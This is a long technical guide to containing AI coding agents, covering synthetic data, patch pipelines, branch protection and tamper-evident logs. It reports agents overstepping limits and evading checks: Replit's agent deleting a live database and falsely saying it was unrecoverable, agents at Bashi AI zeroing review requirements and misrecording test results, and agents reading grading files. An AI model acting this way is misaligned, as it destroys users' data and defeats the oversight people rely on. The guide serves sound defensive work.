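Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems* reports that NIST still considers weak revocation a serious risk for government systems. Short lifetimes reduce that risk because a token stops working within the hour even if nobody can revoke it.

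A broker can also cut off access by no longer adding the secret, which works even if the outside service doesn't support revocation. Tracekit Box does this as soon as a session begins to stop. Its session controller checks for pause or stop orders every two seconds in the first minute and about every 15 seconds after that. A person or program still has to give the order. An automatic response to serious alerts could do so, and the controller could restore access after a false alarm.

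Cutting off the broker does not disable a token that has already leaked. The team should first revoke any renewal secret the attacker may have, such as the app's private key, because otherwise the attacker can replace each token as fast as the team revokes it. The team should then revoke the tokens themselves, and after that look for anything the attacker created while the token worked, such as a deploy key, a second token or a new user account, because these continue to work after the stolen token is revoked.

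## Masked and synthetic data

The last defence is to give the agent nothing worth stealing or destroying. Each of the other barriers can fail through a kernel flaw, a loose allowlist or a careless approval, and revoking a token does not recover data that an attacker has already copied. If the sandbox database contains only invented customers, an attacker who gets past the other barriers cannot steal real customer records from it. If the agent deletes the database, the developer can rebuild it in minutes.

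Masked and synthetic data can't protect everything. The agent in the example job needs the real source code, so an attacker can still steal it. They work best for records about people, because a test usually needs a customer with three orders and an unpaid bill rather than any particular customer.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit is an online service where an AI agent builds apps. In July 2025, its agent deleted the live database of an app that SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building there. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent deleted it after some queries returned nothing, although SaaStr had told it eleven times, in capital letters, to make no changes. It then claimed that nobody could restore the data, but SaaStr recovered it.

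The missing control was a separate test database. Replit used one database for both development and live customers, and SaaStr had not realized this. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "Unacceptable and should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025).

Replit now gives every app a development database and a production database, which live customers use. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database. If it changes the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column, Replit makes the same change in production only when the user publishes the app and approves the change. The user can first try the new version on a temporary copy of production. The agent can therefore no longer wipe live records with one command, but a user who ignores the warning about a removed column will still lose the data in that column.

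Separation has to cover every path to the data. In Replit's older system, copying an app also copied the address of its database, so both apps used the same one. Replit did not shut down these shared databases until June 2026.

For most apps, the agent can also read production data through a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. This helps with debugging and prevents deletion, but a hijacked agent could still steal customers' addresses. To prevent that, the developer has to replace the records with masked or synthetic ones.

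### Four substitutes for real records

| Substitute | How to make it | What is still real | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset | copy a few hundred records unchanged | everything in those records | limiting the size of a loss |
| Masked copy | replace the sensitive values for good | the other columns and the links between records | most testing and debugging |
| Tokenised copy | replace each sensitive value with a random stand-in, and keep the list of pairs outside the sandbox | the other columns and the links between records | work whose results must lead back to real people |
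| Synthetic data | invent records from rules, or with a model trained on real records | nothing with rules; general patterns and sometimes traces of individuals with a model | new features, demonstrations and load tests |

A subset of the real data is a poor defence by itself. If a shop copies the records of 500 of its 50,000 customers, a thief who steals the copy still gets everything in those 500 records. But a subset is a good starting point for a masked copy, because there is less data to check.

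Tokenisation, which is unrelated to access tokens, replaces each real value with a random stand-in and keeps a list of the pairs. For example, an agent asked to find customers whom a shop charged twice might return twelve stand-ins. A program outside the sandbox then looks up the real customers and refunds them. Nobody can compute the original value from a random stand-in, but the list of pairs is as sensitive as the original data.

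### A masked database for the example job

Suppose the project in the example job is an online shop, and the failing test needs customer records. The team prepares a masked copy on a machine the agent can't reach. It first copies the rows for 500 customers, along with their orders and support messages. If the team sampled each table separately, some orders would refer to customers missing from the copy, and the database might refuse to load them.

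The next step is to find the sensitive columns. Names such as `email` help, but a column named `ref2` may contain phone numbers, so a program should also scan the values. An allowlist of columns that can be copied unchanged, with all others replaced or blanked, is safer because it also masks sensitive columns added later, such as one for passport numbers.

Replacement values have to agree wherever the same customer appears:

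| Column | Real value | Value in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| `customers.id` | 48213 | 700192 |
| `customers.name` | Alice Moreno | Priya Holt |
| `customers.email` | alice@moreno.example | c700192@mail.test |
| `orders.customer_id` | 48213 | 700192 |
| `orders.receipt_email` | alice@moreno.example | c700192@mail.test |

If the two IDs differed, Alice's orders wouldn't match any customer, and the test could fail for a reason unrelated to the bug. Off-the-shelf tools don't always keep replacements consistent. *SurrogateShield* (2026) points out that Presidio, Microsoft's widely used open-source tool for finding and replacing personal data, doesn't guarantee that an invented replacement has the same type as the original or stays unique across sessions.

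The team then checks that the copy still meets the shop's rules, for example that every email address is unique and every card number passes its checksum. It also searches the copy for the original names, addresses and numbers, and stops if it finds one. When the job ends, the controller deletes the database and the sandbox's temporary disk. The unmasked extract on the preparation machine is the most dangerous file in the process, so the team should delete it as soon as the masked copy is ready and make sure that no routine backup contains it.

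### Why a plain hash does not hide a phone number

A hash function is a simple way to get the same replacement every time. It turns any input into a fixed-length string and can't be run backwards. But an attacker who knows which function the team used can hash every possible phone number and look for matches, so hashing alone doesn't make phone numbers safe, though many developers think it does.

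A ten-digit number has 10¹⁰ possible values. At 10⁹ hashes a second, a speed that one modern graphics card can exceed with a fast hash function, trying them all takes

10¹⁰ ÷ 10⁹ = 10 seconds.

One pass recovers every phone number in the database. Adding a different random value, or salt, to each customer's number before hashing forces the attacker to repeat the search for each customer. If the copy includes the salts, the search time for 500 customers rises to about 83 minutes. But salting also gives the same number different hashes in different rows, so the hashes can no longer be used to match those rows.

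The usual remedy is a keyed pseudonym, computed from the value and a secret key with a function called HMAC. Aghili, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *SDLog*, a study of sensitive data in software logs, that earlier researchers hid IP addresses this way. The attacker can still list all 10¹⁰ phone numbers, but can't compute their pseudonyms without the key. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many to try.

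The masking key and any program that applies it on request have to stay outside the sandbox. Otherwise a script could submit phone numbers one after another and compare the results with the database. For a test database, the team can destroy the key once the copy is ready. Using a new key for each copy prevents an attacker from matching customers between two leaked copies.

### Format-preserving encryption

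An HMAC pseudonym is a long string, and the shop's phone column may accept only ten digits. The team could convert the string to a number and keep ten digits, but two customers might then get the same number. With n customers, the expected number of clashing pairs is about n² ÷ (2 × 10¹⁰). That is roughly one in 80,000 for 500 customers, which is negligible, but 0.5 for 100,000 customers. If the database requires unique phone numbers, a clash would stop the database from loading.

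Format-preserving encryption avoids clashes because it is reversible, so two different numbers can't encrypt to the same value. Dworkin and Mouha (2025), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, a NIST draft, use the nine-digit US Social Security number to show why it is needed. Ordinary encryption works on bits, so its output may have more than nine digits and not fit the column. The draft's method, FF1, encrypts nine digits as nine digits. It splits them into two parts, alters one part with a keyed function of the other, swaps their roles and repeats this for several rounds.

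NIST approved FF1 and another method, FF3, in 2016. Researchers later found weaknesses in both. The 2025 draft drops FF3 and forbids using FF1 on small sets of possible values, such as the 10,000 four-digit PINs, which earlier guidance only advised against. In *Comments on NIST 800-38G* (2025), Ericsson objects that dropping FF3 leaves a single approved method and asks NIST to hold a competition for new ones.

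FF1 also takes a "tweak", an extra input that changes the result and need not be secret. Dworkin and Mouha consider varying the tweak especially important when there are few possible values. In the shop's database, the customer ID could serve as the tweak. Both the customer table and the order table store it with the phone number, so a customer's number would still encrypt to the same value in both.

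Anyone with the encryption key can decrypt the whole column, which is a reason to prefer HMAC where the format doesn't matter. Neither method makes the database anonymous. Dworkin and Mouha warn in a footnote that sanitising personal data, by encryption or otherwise, may not give strong assurance against re-identification.

### What the remaining columns reveal

The standard example is an old study, cited by Aghili and colleagues, in which Latanya Sweeney found that postcode, date of birth and sex were enough to single out over 86% of US citizens.

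A rough calculation shows why the figure is so high. Suppose 8,000 people live in a postcode area and their ages are spread evenly over 80 years. There are 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex, far more than there are people. The chance that none of the other 7,999 residents shares a given person's combination is

(1 − 1/58,400)⁷⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 87%.

An attacker can match these three columns against a list that includes names, such as an electoral roll. A secret key does not prevent this, because the attacker never has to reverse a pseudonym.

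Coarser values make people harder to identify. If the copy keeps only the year of birth, there are 160 combinations, each shared by about 50 people. Order histories are harder to disguise because few customers bought the same five things on the same five days. The team can shift all of one customer's dates by the same random number of days, which preserves the gaps between orders. But somebody who knows that the shop's biggest customer is a certain hotel will probably still find its records.

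### Inventing records

Records invented from rules carry no such risk. The agent can write the generator, because it needs only the names and types of the columns. These records are probably enough for the example job, but the rules produce only the situations their author thought of.

A model trained on real records can reproduce patterns that nobody specified. A simple model counts how often values occur together, such as age group and payment method, and draws new records from those counts. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that has been added to real records, then generates new records from pure noise. *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the work as balancing fidelity against privacy.

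A model that generates synthetic data may memorise the records of unusual people, which puts their privacy at risk. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This can reveal a diagnosis if the data is a clinic's patient list, though it reveals little if the data comes from a shop.

Developers often check synthetic data by measuring how far each record is from the closest real one. *Membership Inference over Diffusion-models-based Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) argues that this measure doesn't account for attacks on the model. TabSyn, a diffusion generator, withstood the attacks in that study, which is encouraging, but a generator that resists one attack may fail against another. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (2025) compared attacks across 9 generators and 57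 datasets and found that no attack was consistently the best.

Most business databases also consist of several linked tables, but until recently researchers had tested only single tables, according to *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (2026). The competition it describes included linked tables.

Stronger protection may make the data less useful, but there is little evidence on how much. *Privacy-Preserving Tabular Synthetic Data Generation Using TabularARGN* (2025) reports that adding two safeguards to the generator substantially reduced the success of membership attacks on the records tested. The paper leaves a rigorous test of data quality under those safeguards to future work, so a team that wants to use such data for debugging has to check whether its bugs still occur with it.

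### What differential privacy guarantees

One of the safeguards in that test was differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect a result. Take two databases that are identical except that one includes Alice's data. A method is differentially private with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every possible result,

P(result with Alice) ≤ e^ε × P(result without Alice),

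and the same holds with the two swapped. A smaller ε means that the result depends less on Alice.

Suppose the question is how many customers have an overdue bill, and the true answer is 12 with Alice and 11 without her. A program can satisfy the definition by adding random noise from a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, the Laplace distribution, whose average size is 1/ε. An attacker who thought there was a 50% chance that Alice had an overdue bill can then learn only so much:

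| ε | e^ε | The attacker's 50% can rise to at most | Average error in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 10 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 1 |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 0.2 |

At ε = 0.1 Alice is well protected, but an average error of 10 makes a count of 12 useless, though it would hardly matter in a count of 12,000. Differential privacy therefore suits questions about large groups and is little help in finding the one record that crashes a program.

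Privacy losses add up, so ten answers at ε = 0.1 each have a total loss of ε = 1. An agent that can ask thousands of questions therefore needs a fixed privacy budget, which a program outside the sandbox enforces. A synthetic dataset from a differentially private model avoids this problem because only the training uses the budget, and the agent can then query the synthetic records any number of times without further privacy loss.

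It also matters whether the guarantee covers a person or a row. If it covers one order at ε = 0.1, a customer with 40 orders is guaranteed only ε = 4, and the attacker's confidence could rise from 50% to 98%. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is meant to help organisations judge such claims. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that re-identification will be impossible. No useful value of ε supports that promise, so a buyer should ask what ε is and whether it covers a person or a row.

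### Free text

Columns are relatively easy because a program knows where each value is. In a support message, a name or an illness can appear anywhere.

Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested redaction tools on 1,067 American police reports. Presidio left at least one name in 71.3% of the reports, OpenAI's Privacy Filter in 66.6%, and GABRIEL, another OpenAI tool, in 22.8% when it ran on GPT-5.4. The researchers' own tool, bc2, left at least one name in 2.1%.

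Counting a long report as a failure because of one missed name is strict, but an attacker may need only one name. A detector that sounds accurate can do badly by this standard. If it finds 99% of names and a report contains 50, the chance that it finds them all is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

Much of bc2's advantage came from the researchers studying its mistakes and rewriting its instructions. An earlier version left names in 11.1% of the reports and missed abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman. The researchers tested the new version on the same reports, so it would probably do somewhat worse on others.

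Names are also among the easier items to detect. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items, such as religion, criminal offences and dates of birth, while GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Newer models may well find more. But sending text to a hosted model for redaction discloses it to another company, an objection *SurrogateShield* raises against cloud detection services.

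Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what to hide. In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to redact documents. The participants agreed with the researchers' labels on 89.4% of the items that always need hiding, such as passwords, but on only 47.7% of those that depend on context. The best models averaged 0.71 out of 1 across all 200 documents, on a score that penalises both missed items and needless redactions. On a smaller set, they scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for humans.

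With error rates like these, the shop should use invented support messages in the copy instead of real ones. If the bug concerns the text itself, a person can read and clean the few messages that trigger it.

### Logs and screenshots

Agents often debug from logs, which most teams search for sensitive values with regular expressions. Aghili and colleagues collected 41 regular expressions from research papers and three companies and ran them on 32,000 log lines from 16 systems. For each type of value, they selected the expression with the best balance of misses and false alarms. The selected expressions found 85.1% of IP addresses and 72.0% of usernames, but only 23.5% of identifiers and 8.1% of port numbers.

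A pattern for MAC addresses, which identify network hardware, matched none of them because it required each address to be alone on its line. After a slight correction, it matched all of them. The order in which the patterns ran also affected the results, with the pattern for web addresses matching 99.2% of them in some orders and 9.4% in others.

A team that cares more about preventing leaks than keeping logs readable can use broader patterns. One such pattern found 99.7% of IP addresses, but about two-thirds of its matches were not IP addresses. The researchers' own trained model found 91.2% of all sensitive values in logs from systems it had not been trained on, and 99.5% after training on 100 lines from the system being tested. Labelling 100 lines takes little time. It is better still if the shop's code logs only the customer's ID and never an email address.

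Screenshots are harder to mask. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested eight models on 4,080 screenshots from agents' sessions on phones and PCs. On average, the models found 52.9% of the private items on Android screens but only 13.5% on PC screens, which tend to be more crowded. Some of the misses were errors of position, because a model had to mark the right area as well as read the right text, but a black box in the wrong place still leaves the item visible.

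Shen and Xu (2026) point out in *CAPED* that general masking can also hide too much, including the buttons an agent needs. Their system identifies what the task requires and hides other private content before a screenshot leaves the phone, but it still makes some tasks harder to complete. For testing a website, a simpler solution is to give the agent an account filled with invented data, so the screenshots contain nothing private.

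### Decoy records

A team can also plant values that have no legitimate use and watch for them. A decoy customer might have an email address at a domain the team owns, so that any message to it suggests somebody has taken the list. A decoy password for a service that only records login attempts works the same way. The egress proxy can search outgoing traffic for these values, much as Tracekit Box checks for a misplaced placeholder.

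If each job's copy of the database contains different decoys, a decoy that turns up elsewhere shows which job's copy leaked. Several decoys per copy are better than one, because a thief may take only part of the data. With ten decoys among 500 customer records, someone who copies a random tenth of the records has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing all ten.

If no decoy triggers an alert, that is only weak evidence that nothing has leaked. A script can encrypt the records before sending them, so the proxy can't match the decoy strings, and a thief may never write to the decoy address. Decoys also cause false alarms if the agent runs a legitimate test that emails every customer. They add very little work, but they detect a theft only after it has happened.

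### Bugs that appear only in real data

Developers object, with good reason, that clean test data hides the bugs they are looking for. Suppose the shop's program crashes on phone numbers with an extension, such as "x204". Masking has replaced every number with ten digits, so the crash won't occur in testing. Tests will also miss a bug triggered by a 29 February birthday if the copy keeps only the year of birth.

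It makes sense to give an agent access to data in stages, and most bugs won't need the later ones. The agent starts with invented records. If it can't reproduce the failure, it gets a masked copy. If that fails too, a program outside the sandbox can describe the real data without revealing it. For example, the program could replace every digit in the phone column with 9 and every letter with a, then count the resulting patterns. It might find 48,112 numbers of the form 9999999999 and three of the form 9999999999 a999. The agent can then reproduce the crash by adding a few invented numbers with extensions to its own database.

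A common privacy rule is to withhold any count below a threshold such as ten, but here that would hide the three numbers that explain the bug. So a person should review the rare patterns and release the harmless ones. The pattern of a phone number reveals very little, but the pattern of an unusual surname could identify a family.

The agent must not write these queries freely, even if they may return only summaries. In SQL, `MAX(email)` counts as a summary but returns somebody's real address. Error messages can also leak data, because some databases quote the value that caused the error. Counts that are harmless alone can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose 12 customers in a postcode have overdue bills, and 11 do when the query excludes people born on 3 May 1971. If only one customer there was born on that date, that customer has an overdue bill. A minimum count of ten would allow both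 queries. The team can write a short list of permitted queries in advance, or add differentially private noise to the results and enforce a privacy budget.

Before release, the fix may need a test on real records. The controller can run the test in another sandbox, with a copy of the data and no network, and return only "pass" or "fail" to the agent. Since the agent wrote the code, it could make the result depend on a customer's data, so each run can leak one bit. A ten-digit phone number contains log₂ 10¹⁰, or about 33 bits. With a limit of 20 runs, the results can't reveal a complete number, as long as their timing reveals nothing.

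If the test fails and the agent can't work out why, a developer can open the failing record and describe the problem to the agent. For example, the developer can say that the phone number has an extension, which is all the agent needs to know.

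## Bringing an agent's changes back safely

Once the test passes, somebody has to take the fix out of the sandbox and run it. The agent's code then has the access of whoever runs it, which is usually far more than the agent had. In the example job, a colleague downloads the pull request and types `npm install`. The new library's install script, which ran under tight limits in the sandbox, now runs on a laptop with SSH keys and an open network connection. A hijacked agent can therefore do damage outside its sandbox without breaking out, by putting something harmful in the project for someone else to run.

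### Files that run later

The harmful part need not be in the program's own code. Most projects also contain files that other software runs or obeys automatically:

| File | When it takes effect | Whose access it gets |
|---|---|---|
| `.github/workflows/*.yml`, build workflows | someone pushes a branch or opens a pull request | the build job's, including its secrets |
| `.husky/pre-commit`, a Git hook stored in the project | a developer commits | the developer's |
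| `.vscode/tasks.json`, editor tasks | a developer runs a task, or opens the folder if automatic tasks are on | the developer's |
| `package.json`, which can contain install scripts | anyone runs `npm install` | that person's or build job's |
| `AGENTS.md`, instructions for agents | the next agent session starts | the next agent's |
| `.claude/settings.json`, which can contain harness hooks | the next session reaches a set point, such as a tool call | the harness's, often outside the sandbox |

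*YUL* (2026), a paper on supply-chain security for coding agents, points out that harness hooks run at fixed points in the agent's loop whatever the model decides. That makes them good for enforcing rules, but a hook planted by a hijacked agent would run just as reliably. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that several coding tools had trusted files that were written inside the sandbox, and that most of the vendors had patched their tools.

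Several products make some of these files read-only while the agent works, so nobody has to remember to check them afterwards. Ordinary jobs rarely need to change them. Codex protects `.git` even when it is a pointer to a folder elsewhere. But OpenAI promises to protect Codex's other two folders, `.agents` and `.codex`, only if they already exist, so a team should test whether a command can create them.

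Read-only rules can't cover every file in the table. The example job has to edit `package.json` to update the library, and some jobs only repair a build workflow. Changes to those files have to be checked when the work leaves the sandbox.

### Tracekit Box's patch pipeline

A patch is a text file that lists the lines to add and remove in each file. Ark, the research prototype in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), works on a temporary copy of the project. It checks that each patch is well formed and shows it to the user. If the user approves, Ark applies the patch to the copy with `git apply`.

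Tracekit Box also gives the agent a copy, without the `.git` folder, but it treats the patch itself as a possible attack. It never runs `git apply` on the developer's real files. Ghosh describes a longer route:

1. When the session stops, a program in the micro-VM exports the changes as a patch. The original files are on a read-only disk and every change is on a second disk, so the patch contains only what the job changed.
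2. The host reads the patch with a strict parser and refuses any path that leads outside the project.
3. Git reads the same patch in an empty folder. If its reading differs from the parser's, the process stops.
4. Git builds the new files in a scratch folder. It ignores the user's own settings there, so none of the user's hooks or filter programs run on the agent's patch.
5. The signer decides on each file, using its path, a hash of its new content and details such as whether it is a link. One refusal stops the whole patch.
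6. The host checks that nobody has changed the project's files in the meantime.
7. The host writes each approved file itself, and never through a linked folder that could lead elsewhere.

Fuzzing found a case where the two readings of a patch differed, which justifies comparing them. Patches use the name `/dev/null` to mark a file that the change creates or deletes. If the patch lacks a second line confirming this, Git treats the name as a real file called `dev/null`, whereas Ghosh's parser still treated the change as a creation or deletion. A difference like that could let the signer approve one change while Git makes another. The parser now rejects such patches.

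The person applying a patch must consent separately, with the option `--allow-sensitive`, to changes in files that affect later automation. These files include build workflows, stored Git hooks, editor tasks, credential files and `.gitattributes`, which can make Git run a filter program on chosen files. Tracekit Box's GitHub Action, which applies patches automatically, never uses this option. An orchestrator that manages sandboxes through Tracekit Box's tool interface can't apply patches.

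Ghosh's list leaves out `package.json` and `AGENTS.md`. A team could add both, but asking for consent at every dependency update would soon become routine. A narrower rule could flag `package.json` only when a patch changes its scripts or adds a package.

Tracekit Box can't undo a patch. If a write fails halfway, it lists the files it has already written and leaves them in place. Starting from a separate branch with no uncommitted changes, as OpenAI advises for Codex, also helps here because Git can then restore the previous state. The pipeline ensures that the developer gets exactly the files the signer approved, but a backdoor in an ordinary source file would pass all seven steps, so somebody still has to review the code.

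A file system can add checks on an agent's changes without prompting the user more often. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system for agents, and tested it on 112 routine tasks. YoloFS matched the baseline's success rate with fewer user interactions.

### Terok's intermediate repository

A patch shows only the end result, but developers often want an agent's separate commits too. Terok keeps them in a Git repository on the host that stands in for GitHub. It creates this repository before each task and fills it from the main one. The agent can commit, branch and merge there without supervision. The user then chooses which commits or files to forward and when to bring in newer work from colleagues. The agent can't read any branch the user leaves out of this repository.

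The user can check the combined result instead of dozens of small steps. Vyskočil and colleagues admit that this check is still a burden and "certainly not trivial", especially if the agent is hiding something.

Reviewing only the final changes is safe only if the user forwards them without the agent's commit history. Suppose a hijacked agent adds a file containing a stolen password in one commit and deletes the file in the next. The file doesn't appear in the final comparison, but anyone who receives both commits can recover it. The user can avoid this by combining the approved changes into one new commit, with a new message, outside the sandbox.

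The user should also read the changes before checking out the agent's branch. In a project that uses Husky, a tool that stores Git hooks among the project's files, checking out a branch can run a hook the agent has just written.

A rule could automate some of this work. For example, the intermediate repository could reject any push that changes a build workflow and automatically forward changes to documentation.

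### Build jobs without production secrets

When a branch reaches GitHub, the build service often runs the branch's tests before anyone has read the code. If the job has a production password in an environment variable, a test written by the agent can read it without any change to the workflow file. If the agent can change that file, it can also request any secret that GitHub stores for the whole repository.

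The job that tests unreviewed code should have no production secrets and only limited network access. In Ghosh's three-job workflow, the job that runs the agent's code has no secrets at all. The job that deploys the program should rebuild it from the reviewed commit rather than reuse files or caches from the test job, because the agent's code may have altered them.

### Protected branches

GitHub can protect a branch by accepting only changes that meet set conditions, usually approval from someone other than the author and a passing test run. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, shows how this protection can fail. He leads engineering at Bashi AI, a London start-up where agents contributed to at least 657 of 786 pull requests merged between July and October 2026.

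From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main branch met both conditions, excluding those by an automatic dependency updater. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an agent using Manji's GitHub account. In 57 of those, the change was also marked as agent work. Manji kept no record of which approvals he had decided himself, and GitHub records only the account, so a person may have looked at some of the 71 changes.

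The shared account could also change the protection settings. On 29 September, before the rule was used consistently, an agent's script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. On 1 October, a merge script checked a summary status instead of the required test and recorded four merges as having passed when they had not.

Written instructions did little to prevent this. In August, an agent told to research and take no action merged two pull requests. Technical mechanisms fully enforced only three of the 45 standing corrections the team wrote for its agents.

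This evidence comes from one company with three engineers, and Manji directed the agents he was studying. The weakness is more general, though, because on GitHub the permission to open a pull request also includes permission to submit reviews. Giving the agent its own identity is therefore not enough. Manji recommends listing only people in the code-owners file, requiring approval from one of them, and letting only people change the protection settings. His team had not yet tried these measures.

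An approval should also apply only to the exact version the reviewer approved. GitHub cancelled 106 approvals at Bashi AI because a later commit had changed the branch, and reviewers almost always had to approve again. Unprotected branches had no such rule, and on 14 October an agent merged seven pull requests into working branches in 58 seconds. Six of them had outdated approvals and were merged before their tests had started. The combined change still had to pass the full check before it reached the main branch.

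### Can reviewers keep up?

The best evidence on the volume of code to review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company had asked its engineers to double their output with AI. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

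| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For the same author and month, AI-written pull requests were about as likely as others to get a human review. The decline in review therefore seems to come from volume rather than from reviewers trusting AI code more. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary bugs, but it is little evidence against sabotage, because developers would not reverse a backdoor they hadn't noticed.

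*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI. Weighting the results by contributor removed that gap. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

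In the public repositories that *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares, 71% of agent-written pull requests had a recorded review, but agents alone did most of those reviews. Only about 30% of all the agent-written pull requests had a recorded human review, though maintainers may read code without leaving a comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that among people who wrote changes with AI, those who didn't own the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members did.

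Reviewers can also be stricter with agents. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at five repositories where nearly all the agent pull requests came from one product, Devin. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agent pull requests and 53% of the human ones. Of the pull requests without such an approval, developers merged 12% of the agent ones and 61% of the human ones, mostly because human authors merged their own work. It is easy to block an agent from merging its own pull requests, so that somebody else has to merge them.

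### What automated checks add

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of agent code is unsustainable, because the queue grows as agents get faster and review becomes a formality. It proposes that independent agents review the code and that people step in only when those agents are unsure or a change crosses a set risk threshold. Data from He and colleagues support its account of the problem, but its solution is weaker against an attacker, because the reviewing agent reads the same project and can be misled by the same hidden instructions. Vyskočil and colleagues raise this objection to any design in which one agent guards another.

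A small experiment by Winninger suggests that stricter coding rules make automated review more effective. He had 11 backdoors planted in a Python program of about 500 lines, and the ordinary tests detected none of them. A small model then reviewed the program one function at a time and found six. It found nine when the program had to state its rules in a form that tools could enforce, such as "a number between 0 and 1", nine when it instead had a simple tool for looking up documentation, and ten with both.

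Winninger calls the result preliminary. With an earlier set of review instructions, the model did slightly worse on the stricter program than on the ordinary one. The stricter rules alone also led to more false alarms.

Fixed rules check for less but are harder to fool, since they don't interpret the text they check. A short program can list every changed file that will be executed later. It can also confirm that each package in `package-lock.json`, a long generated file that few people read, comes from the expected registry. Running the project's original tests against the new code can show whether the agent made a failing test pass by weakening it.

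That leaves reviewers more time for what these checks miss. Both of Manji's engineers said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code they were reviewing. One ran a new test five times, and it failed three times, although it had passed in the build service. In the example job, the colleague could run the shop in a sandbox with unusual invented orders, then read the new install script and the few lines that call the renamed functions.

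## Logs that can be checked and replayed

A reviewer can read every line of the agent's fix and still not know what the new library's install script did while the job ran. The harness keeps a trajectory, a list of the model's messages, tool calls and results, but its entry for that step may contain only `npm install` and a success code. The reviewer also has to check the trajectory itself, because a hostile script can edit it if the harness runs inside the sandbox.

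*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a script that uploads the user's private SSH keys and then runs the check the user expects. The agent's trajectory contains one successful tool call, but a log of the step's system calls contains the key file the script opened and the server it connected to.

A program outside the sandbox keeps a boundary log, a record of everything that enters or leaves the sandbox. Code inside can't edit the log, and the log doesn't rely on the agent's account of its own work.

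### What the log contains and what it misses

Ghosh's micro-VM system, Tracekit Box, keeps a boundary log for each job. Its signer, which runs on the host, signs an entry before a command starts, a connection opens or a file reaches the developer's project, and can refuse any of them. For the example job, the log would contain entries like these:

| Event | What the entry contains | What it leaves out |
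|---|---|---|
| Command sent into the micro-VM | the full command line, its folder and later its exit code | the programs that command starts |
| Connection | the host and port, such as `registry.npmjs.org` on 443 | what the program sent |
| Secret use | the secret's name and the host that received it | the secret |
| Model call | the host, path, status and size | the prompt and the answer |
| File write | the path and a hash of the new content | the reason for the change |

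How much of the agent's work appears in the log depends on where the harness runs. If the harness runs outside the micro-VM and sends in each command, the log has an entry for every command. If the whole agent runs inside, the log has one entry for its launch and none for the commands it then runs. An install script that tampers with the tests would leave no trace of its own, because nothing it did left the micro-VM until the changed files came out.

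A recorder inside the micro-VM can fill this gap. AgentSpy uses the Linux kernel's audit system to log the system calls of the agent and every program it starts. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 task-model combinations in which the agent passed every test in all three runs. In 16 of them, at least one run included activity unrelated to the task. In six, the agent had read the files used to grade it.

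They also ran five kinds of attack hidden in an agent's instructions. The agent carried out the attack in 18 runs, and fixed rules on system calls detected 14 of those, with no false alarms in the other 32 runs. All four misses were the same backdoor, which added an attacker's address to the project's Git settings. That change stayed inside the workspace, where the rules allow writing. Since there was only one example of each kind of attack, the detection rate is weak evidence of how well the rules would detect attacks in general.

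The recording caused no significant slowdown in any of 12 comparisons. But each comparison had only ten runs with recording and ten without, and run times varied so much that the comparisons could have detected only a large slowdown.

Ghosh left such a recorder out of Tracekit Box because hostile code with administrator rights in the micro-VM could stop it or feed it false information. He plans to add one later and compare its entries with the boundary log. Even an unreliable recorder would be useful for this, because a connection that appears only in the boundary log would suggest that something inside the micro-VM had interfered with the recording.

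### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Anyone who can write to an ordinary log file can usually edit it too. A hash chain makes edits detectable by including the previous hash in each new one. If rᵢ is the i-th record and H is a hash function, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ),

where ‖ means joining the two end to end. Suppose a log has 102 records and somebody changes the 40th. Its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it.

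The editor could recompute all 63 hashes from the 40th onwards in well under a second. The chain therefore helps only if someone has signed the last hash or stored a copy where the editor can't reach it. Cutting records off the end also leaves a valid, shorter chain. Tracekit Box writes a final record when it closes a run, so a reader can tell if the end is missing.

Checking a record with a Merkle tree takes far less data than checking it against the end of a chain, which requires every later record. The signer hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only the root hash remains. To prove a record is in the tree, the signer supplies the neighbouring hash at each level. The verifier hashes the record's hash with each neighbour in turn and compares the result with the signed root.

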